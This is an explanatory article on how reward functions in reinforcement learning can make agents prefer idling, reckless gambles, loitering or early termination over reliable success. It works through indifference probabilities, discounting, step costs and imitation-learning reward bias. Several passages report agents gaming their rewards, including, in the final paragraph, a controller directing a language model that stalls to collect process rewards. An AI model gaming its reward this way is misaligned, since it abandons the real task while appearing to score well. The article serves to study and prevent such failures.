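# Reward functions that prefer doing nothing, or a dangerous gamble, to reliable success

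## What is a reward function, and what should it say about doing nothing?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from numerical scores. Each time the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a score. Training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces the scores is called the reward function. A designer might write one by hand, adding points for reaching the goal and subtracting points for an accident, and perhaps a few for every second that passes. If the designer picks the wrong numbers, the agent may score best by doing nothing, ending the task early, or running a risk of disaster that nobody would accept.

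Suppose a small wheeled robot carries parcels from a depot to an office across a busy road. Each morning has one of three outcomes: the robot delivers the parcel (success), stays on its charging dock (idle), or sets out and seriously injures somebody at the crossing (crash).

### Rewards, returns and costs

Time is divided into steps, say one per second. At each step the robot is in some situation and takes an action, such as rolling forward, braking or staying put. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A policy may include randomness, in which case it gives each action a probability. A run from start to end is a trajectory. When a task has a definite end, after which the agent starts again, researchers also call the run an episode. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, contrasts such tasks with continual ones, where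 the agent may act forever.

The reward function assigns a number to each step. The robot's reward function might give +10 on the step where it hands over the parcel, −50 on the step where it hits someone, and 0 on every other step. The return, G, is the sum of the rewards over one trajectory. A successful trip therefore has a return of 10, a crash has −50, and a day on the dock has 0.

Many systems also give less weight to later rewards. A discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so that G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99 and the agent gets a reward of 1 at the end of its task. Arriving after 15 steps is worth 0.86 and arriving after 17 steps is worth 0.84, which gives the agent a mild incentive to hurry.

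How much a discount factor of 0.99 matters depends on how short the time steps are. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of self-driving software that works in steps of a tenth of a second. With γ at 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away keeps a tenth of its value, and one 46 seconds away keeps a hundredth. The penalty for a crash shrinks just as fast. Knox advises leaving discounting out of the definition of any task that has an end, whatever the learning algorithm does internally. For the robot, then, γ is 1 and the return is a plain sum of the rewards.

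The same policy can produce a different trajectory each day, because pedestrians step out and pavements ice over. The expected return of a policy is its average return over all the trajectories it might produce, weighted by their probability. This is written J(π) = E[G(τ)], where π is the policy and τ a trajectory. The best policy is by definition the one with the highest expected return. Murphy points out that this is a case of maximising expected utility, a more general principle from the theory of rational choice. A utility function gives a number to each whole outcome. Here the outcomes are trajectories, and their utility is the return.

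Control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and industrial robots, has the same structure under other names. The agent is the controller, its surroundings are the plant, and the number at each step is a cost, which the controller should minimize. A cost is a reward multiplied by −1, so the robot's crash has a cost of 50 and its delivery has a cost of −10. Tedrake (2024) calls reinforcement learning "the machine learning name for optimal control" in *Underactuated Robotics*, the notes for a course at MIT.

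Tedrake also gives an example in which two reasonable cost functions for the same goal lead to different behavior. A controller must push a brick across a frictionless surface to a marked point and bring it to rest there. One designer assigns a cost of 1 for every moment the brick is not at rest on the mark. The best policy is then to push as hard as possible, switch at the right moment to braking as hard as possible, and stop exactly on the mark. Another designer assigns a cost that grows with the square of the brick's distance from the target state. Under the best policy for that cost, the brick approaches the mark ever more slowly and, strictly speaking, never arrives.

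### Why the ranking is not enough

Most people would rank the robot's success above idling, and idling above a crash. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) base their tests for self-driving cars on this ranking in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. In their idle trajectory, the car stays where its owner last parked it. In their crash trajectory, the car drives successfully until it collides halfway to the destination. They presume, plausibly, that any appropriate group of stakeholders would rather leave the car parked than send it to a certain collision.

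The robot's returns of 10, 0 and −50 match the ranking. If there were only two outcomes, the ranking would be enough to determine the best policy. In a board game without draws, for example, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the expected return is the probability of winning. Raising the reward for a win to 1,000 doesn't change the best policy.

This is no longer true once there is a third outcome between the other two. Knox's slides use the same three rewards, 10 for success, 0 for idling and −50 for a crash, in an example where an attempt succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes. The attempt's expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, compared with 0 for idling. The policy with the highest expected return therefore sends the robot out, and the robot injures somebody on one trip in ten. Knox assumes that people would rank this gamble below idling, and concludes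 that a well-aligned reward function must rank gambles, as well as individual outcomes, the way people do.

The general reason is that averages depend on how far apart the numbers are, while a ranking gives only their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. An even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even gamble between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 leaves the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

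The same thing happens to the robot when the designer changes only the penalty for a crash. Suppose the people who run the site would accept at most one serious crash in 100,000 trips. They have a clumsy robot that crashes on one trip in ten and a careful robot that crashes on one trip in a million. Only the careful robot meets their standard. The table gives the expected return of setting out under three reward functions, all of which assign 0 to staying on the dock.

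| Success / idle / crash | Clumsy robot sets out | Careful robot sets out | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 / 0 / −50 | 4 | about 10 | both set out |
| 10 / 0 / −1,000,000 | −99,991 | about 9 | only the careful robot sets out |
| 10 / 0 / −1,000,000,000 | −99,999,991 | about −990 | both stay on the dock |

In every row, success earns more reward than idling, and idling earns more than crashing. Only the middle row leads to the behaviour the site wants, and a designer who checked only the ranking could not tell it from the others. The rows differ in their indifference probability, p*, which is the chance of success at which setting out and staying put have the same expected reward. A short formula gives p* from the three rewards.

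The absolute size of the numbers doesn't affect the choice. A designer could add 100 to the return of every trajectory, so that success is worth 110, idling 100 and a crash 50. The clumsy robot's gamble would then average 104 against 100 for idling, the same margin of 4 as before. Multiplying all three numbers by the same positive factor changes no choice either, so the zero for idling is a convention. The choice depends instead on where idling lies between the other two outcomes. If it is close to success, the robot has little to gain by acting and much to lose, while if it is close to a crash, almost any attempt looks worthwhile.

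### Where the attitude to risk sits

Decision theorists have had a method since the first half of the twentieth century that can be used to find where idling should lie between failure and success. The Stanford entry explains it with holidays. In its example, someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To learn how much better Bangkok is than Amsterdam for her, we can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she no longer cares which she gets. If she stops caring when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. For the robot, the equivalent question is how sure of success its owners must be before they would rather send it than leave it on the dock.

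In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the result that underwrites this method. It concerns a person who chooses among gambles with known odds, and it asks four things of her preferences:

- She can compare any two gambles.
- Her comparisons never run in a circle.
- For any three outcomes, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one for certain.
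- If she likes one gamble at least as much as another, she still does when someone mixes the same third possibility into both, in the same proportion.

If her preferences meet these conditions, we can assign each outcome a number such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average. These numbers, which make up her utility function, are fixed apart from the choice of zero and unit. They reflect both which outcomes she prefers and how much risk she would accept for a given gain.

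Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* explains that the higher the chance of success a person demands before she will gamble, the less risk she is willing to take. She can be cautious in this way and still maximise expected utility. For example, she might turn down an even bet to win or lose £5,000 because each extra pound is worth a little less to her than the one before. The utilities she assigns to sums of money already reflect this caution, and the expected utility formula adds no further penalty for risk. A gamble with an average utility of 4 is therefore exactly as good as a certain outcome with a utility of 4.

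This neutrality makes reward functions hard to get right, because if the −50 for a crash does not already reflect how bad people think a crash is, nothing later in the calculation will correct it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also starts from a person's choices among gambles and derives numbers from them, whereas a designer starts with the numbers, perhaps typing −50 because it looks large next to 10. Those numbers then determine how every possible gamble among the three outcomes is ranked, including many the designer has never thought about.

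People dispute these conditions. The third implies that even a terrible outcome can be worth risking for a modest gain if its probability is small enough, and many people deny that they would accept any chance of death for $10. The Stanford entry replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. That reply seems good enough for delivery robots, since a site that allowed no risk could not let a human courier cross the road either. A separate doubt is whether rewards that arrive step by step can express every attitude to risk. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that they cannot reproduce the standard risk-averse utility functions.

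### Too timid and too reckless

A reward function is misspecified when it ranks policies differently than the people it should serve would. This can happen in many ways, but two opposite errors matter most when success, inaction and disaster are all possible.

A reward function discourages action too much when idling has a higher expected return than an attempt with a good chance of success. The bottom row of the table shows an example. The careful robot would deliver 999,999 parcels in a million without harm, which is well within the risk its owners accept, but leaving the robot on the dock still has the highest expected return.

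A reward function makes an agent too reckless when a gamble with disaster has a higher expected return than a reliably good result. The clumsy robot's trips already suggest this error, but it is clearer when the robot has a safe way to do the job. Suppose it can take an underpass that avoids the road. It then always arrives, but late, and the designer has set the reward for a late delivery at 8. If it crosses the road, it has a 98% chance of a punctual delivery, worth 10, and a 2% chance of a crash, worth −50. Crossing therefore averages 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 8.8. The policy with the highest expected return takes the road and injures somebody on one trip in fifty to avoid being late.

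The timid error is the easier of the two to notice, but it is also easy to misdiagnose, because staying put is sometimes the right choice. Knox and colleagues remark that human drivers sometimes refuse to drive when a collision becomes likely enough, for instance in severe weather, and that people consider a policy with more risk than they accept worse than one that never drives. Suppose a blizzard raises the careful robot's chance of a crash from one in a million to one in a thousand. Under the middle row of the table, which matches what the site wants, setting out is now worth about −990, and the robot should stay on its dock. Under the bottom row, setting out was worth about −990 even on a clear day. An observer would see a stationary robot in both cases, but there is something to fix only when the robot stays put on the clear day.

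Telling the two apart requires knowing the real chance of success as well as the reward function, and outside a casino that chance has to be estimated. The Stanford entry describes a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a dangerous summit. She may have excellent weather records for the region, but she still has to judge how well they were collected and whether they apply to that day. If she stays in camp, she may be weighing the dangers sensibly, she may care too little about the summit, or she may have misjudged the weather.

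## How large must the chance of success be before acting beats doing nothing?

If an attempt can end only in success or a crash, and succeeds with probability p, its expected return is p × G_success + (1 − p) × G_crash. Here each G is the return of the outcome written beside it. Staying on the dock has the return G_idle for certain. The two options are equally good when

p × G_success + (1 − p) × G_crash = G_idle.

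Solving for p gives the indifference probability:

p* = (G_idle − G_crash) / (G_success − G_crash).

The denominator of the fraction is the difference in return between a success and a crash, and the numerator is the difference between idling and a crash. The policy with the highest expected return makes the attempt if the real chance of success is above p* and does nothing if it is below.

This explains the behaviour of the parcel robots. With returns of 10, 0 and −50, p* is 50/60, or about 0.83, so even the clumsy robot, which succeeds nine times in ten, sets out. A crash penalty of a million raises p* to 0.99999, which matches the site's standard of one crash in 100,000 trips. A penalty of a billion raises p* to 0.99999999, and the careful robot, whose chance of success is 0.999999, no longer sets out.

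Probabilities so close to 1 are hard to judge, so converting them to odds can help. Dividing p* by 1 − p* gives (G_idle − G_crash) / (G_success − G_idle), which is the number of successes needed to make up for one crash. For the three penalties above, that number is 5, 100,000 and 100 million, respectively. A designer who knows how many deliveries make up for one crash can calculate the penalty from that number.

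### Does the tipping point always exist?

When a reward function has the usual ranking, with success above idling and idling above crashing, the expected return of an attempt rises linearly from G_crash to G_success as the probability of success, p, rises from 0 to 1. The return from idling lies between these two values, so the attempt matches it at exactly one value of p and beats it at any higher value.

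People's preferences aren't given as linear functions of probability, so we have to assume that some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. This is the third of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which decision theorists call the continuity axiom. Knox and colleagues turn it into a test. Their middle outcome is something the agent can achieve with certainty, often by doing nothing, and the other two are the good and bad results of a risky alternative. In one of their examples, a video-game agent can finish a level with a single move, or first go after extra points and risk running out of time and dying. The designer decides what chance of getting back in time would justify the detour, and compares it with the reward function's p*. Knox and colleagues did this for published driving reward functions.

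Someone who would accept no chance of a crash, however small, violates the axiom, and no finite penalty can represent her preference. Raising the penalty moves p* closer to 1, but p* stays below 1 for any finite penalty. With any three finite rewards in the usual order, acting therefore has a higher expected reward than doing nothing once the chance of a crash is small enough, even if it isn't zero.

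### A robot that succeeds 98.5% of the time

Suppose the robot now carries medicine to a clinic, and a crash wrecks the robot but hurts nobody, so a failure rate of one or two percent might be acceptable. For illustration, a delivery earns $10, a crash costs $1,000, and the designer has set the return for idling at $0.

The indifference probability is then 1,000/1,010, or 0.990. The robot succeeds on 98.5% of its trips, so setting out has an expected return of 0.985 × 10 − 0.015 × 1,000 = −5.15, and the best policy is to stay on the dock.

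The robot almost always succeeds, but in a thousand trips it would earn $9,850 and destroy $15,000 worth of robots. If the three numbers are right, the owners should keep it at home until it drives better.

The table shows how the choice responds to changes in the numbers. The robot's driving is the same in every row.

| Success | Idle | Crash | p* | Expected return of setting out | Best policy |
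| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | −1,000 | 0.990 | −5.15 | stay |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | 0.500 | 9.70 | set out |
| 20 | 0 | −1,000 | 0.980 | 4.70 | set out |
| 10 | −20 | −1,000 | 0.970 | −5.15 | set out |
| 100 | 0 | −10,000 | 0.990 | −51.50 | stay |
| 1,010 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.990 | 994.85 | stay |

Changing the reward for a single outcome changes p*. If a crash is worth −10, p* falls so low that a robot that crashes on 49 trips in 100 would still set out. If idling is worth −20, setting out still has a negative expected return, but it is better than idling.

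The last two rows, which rescale and shift all the returns together, give the same p* as the top row because both changes cancel out of the fraction. Elkan (2001) explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that rescaling changes the unit of account and shifting changes the baseline. The paper is about classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, when some mistakes are worse than others. Elkan shows that, for making decisions, a table of four costs, two for each possible prediction, can be reduced to the probability at which the best prediction switches.

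The robot's three returns likewise reduce to p*. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) uses the same freedom of scale in a design method. Its reward functions are weighted sums of several measured outcomes of a trip, such as duration and cost. Only the proportions between the weights matter, so the method looks for a direction in the space of possible weights and ignores their overall size. It narrows down the direction by asking people to choose between pairs of made-up trajectories, each pair picked so that either answer rules out a large share of the remaining directions.

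The baseline constant has to be added to the return of each whole trajectory. Adding it to every step changes the returns of long trajectories more than those of short ones, which can change the best policy.

When p* is close to 1, modest errors can change the decision. The robot with a 98.5% success rate should set out if a crash costs less than about $657, so a designer who puts the cost of a $600 wreck at $1,000 wrongly keeps it from setting out. Misjudging the success rate can also lead to the wrong choice. In a trial of 200 trips, a robot with a 98.5% success rate would crash three times on average, and one with a 99% rate twice. That is too few trips to tell the two robots apart, even though the break-even point is 99%.

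### Why zero is a poor default for idling

A reward of zero for idling ignores the fact that the clinic didn't get its medicine. If the clinic then has to pay $20 for a courier, idling is worth −20 and p* falls from 0.990 to 0.970, so the same robot on the same road should now make the trip.

Designers often give doing nothing a reward of zero without deciding to. They tend to attach rewards to events such as a delivery or a collision, and a parked robot triggers neither. Knox and colleagues, citing earlier work by Amodei and others, note that leaving an outcome out of a reward function expresses indifference to it. A designer who forgets the courier's bill has in effect made the robot indifferent to that bill.

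A reward of zero for all inaction also treats waiting on the dock the same as stopping halfway across the road. On its dock the robot is in nobody's way, but in the road it holds up traffic, perhaps including an ambulance. If a blocked road costs $50 and the other figures stay the same, p* for carrying on from the middle of the road is 950/1,010, or 0.941. The designer's zero implies a p* of 0.990, so when the chance of success is between 0.941 and 0.990, the robot should clear the road but stays where it is.

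Idling can be scored as zero if every outcome is measured from the same starting point. Adding 20 to each of the returns 10, −20 and −1,000 gives 30, 0 and −980, which lead to the same choices. Idling then scores 0, and a delivery gets credit for the courier it saves. Elkan recommends measuring every benefit from the state of affairs just before the decision, and uses the costs supplied with a well-known collection of German loan applications to illustrate the danger of mixing starting points. Refusing a customer who would have repaid costs 1, the lost profit, and lending to one who defaults costs 5, the lost principal. Lending to a good customer and refusing a bad one both cost 0.

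The published costs are inconsistent, though each seems sensible alone. The two costs for refusing a loan should be equal, because refusal leaves the bank's money unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Elkan shows the problem by comparing two groups of four customers. In the first, the bank lends to one good customer and one bad one and refuses one of each, so it gains 1, loses 5 and ends up 4 down. In the second, it lends to four good customers and ends up 4 ahead. The total costs should therefore differ by 8, but the published costs add up to 6 for the first group and 0 for the second.

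These costs still lead to the right decision on each loan, which is to lend when the chance of repayment exceeds five sixths. Correct accounts give the same threshold, because the profit appears only once, as a cost of refusing. The harm comes when a designer counts it twice. Suppose there is no courier and idling causes no other loss, but the robot's designer sets idling at −10 because a day on the dock forgoes a $10 delivery, and leaves success at +10. Then p* falls to 0.980, and the robot, whose chance of success is 98.5%, sets out on trips that lose money on average. The idle return should include the courier's $20, because somebody actually pays it, but not the forgone $10, which is already counted in the difference between idling and success.

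A crash also leaves the medicine undelivered, so if the $1,000 covers only the wreck, a crash should be worth −1,020. This raises p* only from 0.970 to 0.971. But if a missed delivery cost $500, p* would be 0.495 with that loss left out of the crash and 0.662 with it included. Leaving it out would make the robot attempt deliveries with a chance of success between 0.495 and 0.662, when doing nothing would be better.

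The value of holding back can also vary from case to case, which a single G_idle cannot express. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Approving a genuine payment earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Refusing a genuine payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one earns $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the bank should approve a $100 payment if it is at least 84.5% likely to be genuine, and a $1,000 payment only if it is at least 96.2% likely. The bank should therefore sometimes refuse a large payment that is probably genuine.

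### What discounting does to the choice

The returns so far have been undiscounted sums of rewards. Discounting can reverse the choice between acting and doing nothing, even when there is no risk.

Suppose the goal is worth 10 and lies 300 steps away, each step carries a penalty of 0.01, idling is worth 0, and the robot is certain to arrive. Without discounting, the trip is worth 10 − 3 = 7. With a discount factor of 0.99, the goal keeps about 4.9% of its value and is worth 0.49 at the start. The total step penalty shrinks much less, from 3 to 0.95, because many of the steps come early. The trip is now worth 0.49 − 0.95 = −0.46, so the best policy is to stay put. No p* exists in this case, because even certain success is worth less than doing nothing.

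With these numbers, the robot sets out only for goals up to 238 steps away. Without discounting, it would travel up to 1,000 steps. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 increases the value of the 300-step trip to about 4.8.

Penalising idleness may not be enough to fix this. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, give an example with six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5, where the goal is position 5. An agent at position 0 can step towards the goal or bump against the wall and stay put. A step from any position costs one more than the position's number, so walking from 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Staying at 0 costs 1 per step for ever, so its total cost is infinite. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, staying for ever costs only 10 and walking to the goal costs 11.4, so the best policy is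 to stay at the wall. The agent starts walking only when the discount factor is above roughly 0.916.

Georgiev and colleagues prove that the example is not an isolated case. Whenever an agent could either reach its goal or go round in a loop, there are positive step costs and a discount factor for which looping for ever minimises the discounted cost. They concede that a careful choice of discount factor could prevent this, but they prefer not to use one in robotics. Instead, they would have the agent minimise "truecost", an undiscounted sum of real quantities such as time, energy or money.

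When the outcome is uncertain, the effect of discounting depends on when each outcome occurs. The next table uses the medicine robot example again, with rewards of 10 for success, 0 for idling and −1,000 for a crash, a discount factor of 0.99, and no step costs.

| Success arrives | Crash arrives | p* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| step 300 | step 300 | 0.990 |
| step 300 | step 150 | 0.998 |
| step 150 | step 300 | 0.957 |

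Even if the designer sets the same delivery reward and crash penalty, p* depends on when each arrives. If they arrive together, discounting shrinks both by the same factor and p* doesn't change. If the dangerous crossing comes halfway through the trip, discounting shrinks the crash penalty less than the delivery reward, so p* rises and the robot needs a better chance of success before it sets out. If the harm comes after the reward, as when a damaged battery catches fire some time after the delivery, p* falls and the robot accepts riskier trips.

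Discounting persists because it makes learning easier. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the total return as the ideal objective and the discounted return as a practical one, chosen for its stability. Knox and colleagues found that nearly all the driving papers they reviewed discounted future rewards to help learning. Knox's advice to keep the discount out of the task's definition still seems right. Nobody has established that a fixed discount factor is a good general model of what people want, as Pitis (2019) observes in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*. From seven conditions on rational choice over time, Pitis derives a discount that may vary with the situation and the action, and may temporarily exceed 1. He also proves that rewards with a fixed discount factor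 can reproduce the true utility of the best policy, although they may misjudge worse policies. A fixed discount can therefore be harmless if the designer chooses the rewards to go with it.

In the 300-step example, discounting alone would have reduced the value of the delivery to 0.49, which is still better than idling. The robot stays at home because of the 0.01 penalty for each step.

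## Why do step costs and survival bonuses make agents stall or quit early?

Designers often charge an agent a small step cost to make it hurry. They also pay small survival bonuses to keep an agent going, for instance so that a walking robot learns not to fall over. Unlike a constant added once to every return, a constant paid at every step can change the best policy, because long episodes collect more of it. If the constant is c and an episode lasts T steps, then without discounting

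new return = old return + c × T.

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes a policy's expected return by c times the average length of its episodes. If all episodes are equally long, every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Otherwise, a bonus favours policies with longer episodes and a cost favours those with shorter ones. A large enough constant can reverse the ranking of any two policies whose average episode lengths differ.

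Suppose a goal worth +10 lies 100 steps away and a pit worth −5 lies one step away, and reaching either ends the episode. With a step cost of 0.2, walking to the goal is worth 10 − 20 = −10, while stepping into the pit is worth −5.2, so the best policy is to step into the pit. The best policy changes at a step cost of about 0.15, because the goal is worth 15 points more than the pit but takes 99 more steps to reach. At a step cost of 0.1, walking to the goal is still the best policy, so a designer who picked that value would not have noticed the problem.

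If a bonus of 0.2 per step replaces the cost and episodes last at most 1,000 steps, walking straight to the goal earns 30 (10 for reaching it and 20 in bonuses). Avoiding both the goal and the pit until time runs out earns 200. Any bonus above about 0.011 makes never finishing better than finishing promptly. Raising the goal's reward to 500 would get the agent to the goal, but not quickly. If it can see the clock, its best policy is to loiter for 900 steps, then walk to the goal and arrive on the episode's last step.

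Both problems disappear if the constant continues to apply after the episode ends. If the step cost of 0.2 ran on to step 1,000 whatever the agent did, the goal would be worth −190 and the pit −205, preserving the original gap of 15. Standard learning methods don't do this. *ReBound* (2026), a paper about training cars to drive fast, gives the equations for one of them, Q-learning. Q-learning estimates an action's value as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. When a collision ends the episode, it multiplies the second part by zero, so the agent learns as if everything after the collision and its penalty were worth zero.

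Whether an agent prefers to receive no further reward depends on the rewards it would give up. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves. Death is the worst possible outcome for that agent if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the best if they lie between −1 and 0, so in the second case the agent takes a fatal action whenever it has one.

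### One small grid and five best policies

Changing the step reward can also make an agent more reckless or more cautious, even if success and failure keep the same values. Russell and Norvig show this in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook, using a grid four squares wide and three high with one square walled off. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that hits a wall stays where it is.

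The table gives Russell and Norvig's ranges, rounded, for the reward on every square that isn't an exit. They mention six more policies that are best at other values. The last two columns come from solving the equations for an agent beginning at the start square.

| Reward per step | Best policy | Chance of the bad exit | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below about −1.6 | rush to the nearest exit | 89% | 5.0 |
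| −0.43 to −0.085 | take the shortest way to the good exit, even past the bad one | 2.7% | 6.4 |
| −0.04 | go the long way round | 1.4% | 6.7 |
| −0.022 to 0 | take no risk at all | 0% | 7.7 |
| above 0 | never leave | 0% | no end |

A policy's chances of reaching each of the two exits and its average number of steps are fixed, so its expected return changes linearly with the step reward. AIMA-exercises' *Exercise 17.7* asks students to prove this and to find every step reward at which the best policy changes. For the third row, the exits contribute 0.973 on average. Subtracting 0.04 for each of the 6.68 steps leaves 0.705, the value Russell and Norvig print for the start square.

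In the bottom right corner, directly below the bad exit, the cautious policy in the fourth row makes the agent push against the bottom wall until it slips sideways, which takes ten tries on average. Moving left would take about one step, but the agent would have a one in nine chance of slipping into the bad exit first. Waiting takes nearly nine more steps, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty per step is less than about 0.022.

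In *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, lecture notes on the same grid, Gao (2021) concludes that the best policy becomes more conservative as conditions improve. A step cost therefore also affects how much risk the agent accepts. If a designer raises it to get faster deliveries, the agent becomes more willing to crash, even though the crash penalty hasn't changed.

A newer edition of the textbook removes the 0.04 step penalty from the last move. Hahsler implements that version in *MDP* and finds that the value of the start square rises from 0.705 to 0.745. The best policy stays the same because every finished episode avoids exactly one penalty.

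### When a program learns the reward

A reward function can also contain a per-step constant that nobody chose. In adversarial imitation learning, the agent has no hand-written reward and learns from recordings of an expert. A second program, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's steps from the expert's. For each step, it outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the step came from the expert. A formula then turns D into a reward that is higher when the agent behaves like the expert.

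Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that two common formulas fix the sign of the reward before any learning begins. The formula −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it works as a survival bonus, while log D is never positive, so it works as a step cost. With either one, the reward after an episode ends is zero.

Their example has three states. The expert goes from the first to the second, then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator using the positive formula gives a reward of about 0.30 for the first step and 0.48 for the last. It gives roughly nothing for stepping back from the second state to the first, which the expert never does. With a discount factor of 0.99, copying the expert earns about 0.77. Going back once and then finishing earns about 1.06, because the agent collects the first step's reward twice. The expert's route would earn more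 only if the first step's reward were less than about 2% of the last step's.

In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) find the discount factor at which looping is worth as much as finishing the task. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for an expert action and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, finishing earns R. Alternating forever between a non-expert action and an expert one earns 0, R, 0, R and so on, which has a discounted value of γR/(1 − γ²). This is at least R when γ is 0.618 or more, and nearly 50 times R when γ is 0.99.

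The sign of the reward can substitute for learning from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop along without falling, with a discriminator that had learned nothing, used no recordings and output 0.5 for everything. The agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, because a constant positive reward is enough to teach a robot to stay upright. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible, the same reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

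In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two tests for this problem. Each has three states and lasts at most ten steps, and the agent can move between the first two states or go to the third, which ends the episode. Every state gives a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the agent should keep the episode going in EarlyTerm+ and end it as soon as possible in EarlyTerm−. They ran three published implementations of the same imitation algorithm, with 15 random starts each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random play on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse, so anyone who ran only one of the tests would have thought that at least one implementation worked.

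Freire and colleagues also tested a method that learns rewards from comparisons between pairs of clips, and its performance ranged from random to expert. All the clips were the same length, which in these tests gave them the same return, so comparing them provided no information about whether a step was worth +1 or −1. The agent kept whatever reward it had started with by chance.

Kostrikov and colleagues propose fixing this by treating the end of an episode as a state in which the agent stays forever, and letting the discriminator learn a reward for it. If the expert reaches that state, being there looks like expert behaviour and continues to earn reward. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate its demonstrators.

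One weakness of the repair is that all endings share one state. Jena and colleagues tested the repair in five small gridworlds, along with a formula they call neutral, log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. In the first two, only success ends the episode. In the other three, a mistake such as opening the wrong door or stepping into lava can also end it. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded.

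| Reward | Empty room | Key and door | One door of four | Two doors in order | Lava |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| learned reward for the end | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Agents with the positive reward kept going until the time limit in every world. The learned reward for the end of an episode did worst in the world where opening any of four doors ended the episode but only the red door counted as success. The results come from three training runs per method, and Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of the repair, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern.

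The neutral formula isn't a general solution either. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight formulas on six simulated movement tasks. On Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, the neutral formula scored about zero on a scale where the expert scores 1, while the positive one matched or beat the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues had warned that an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so the neutral formula initially gives it negative rewards and it learns to end the episode early.

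Wang suggests that the bias towards survival may be less widespread than people thought. The choice of tasks weakens that conclusion, since falling over ends the episode in all three, so a bias towards survival helps the agent. The results on HalfCheetah and Reacher are more informative because every episode has the same length. All eight formulas, whether positive, negative or neutral, scored between 0.89 and 1.11 on those two tasks, as the c × T rule predicts.

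### Agents that quit, stall or die

In Crafter, a survival game, the agent earns a reward the first time it reaches each of a fixed list of achievements. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes an agent that often walked into lava after reaching them all. It had no more rewards to earn, and staying alive risked a small penalty for every drop in health, while death by lava carried no penalty.

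Even a penalty meant to keep an agent alive can make it quit early. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) describes an artificial "fear" signal, one version of which was slightly negative at every step. That version acted as a step cost, so ending the game became the best policy and episodes got shorter.

A survival bonus can also turn into a step cost by accident. The code behind *PhySA* (2026) gave a simulated humanoid a bonus whenever its height was at least 1.1 metres. When the researchers reused the code for the G1, a robot 0.793 metres tall, it never received the bonus and instead lost 10 points at every step. A robot penalised this way loses fewer points by falling over early if the fall ends the episode. Scaling the threshold to the robot's height fixed the problem, and the G1 then received the bonus 94.1% of the time.

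Agents stall when they can collect a reward repeatedly on the way to a goal. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent must climb a ladder to fetch a key. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment in which a learned reward function rewarded being close to success, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Wheeler and Lofwall report a similar result in *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, where a small controller directs a language model as it repairs programs. When they rewarded intermediate steps, the average episode grew from 5.2 to 14.5 steps, and the share of actions that ended the attempt fell from 19% to 4%. The controller solved none of the held-out problems in any of five training runs.

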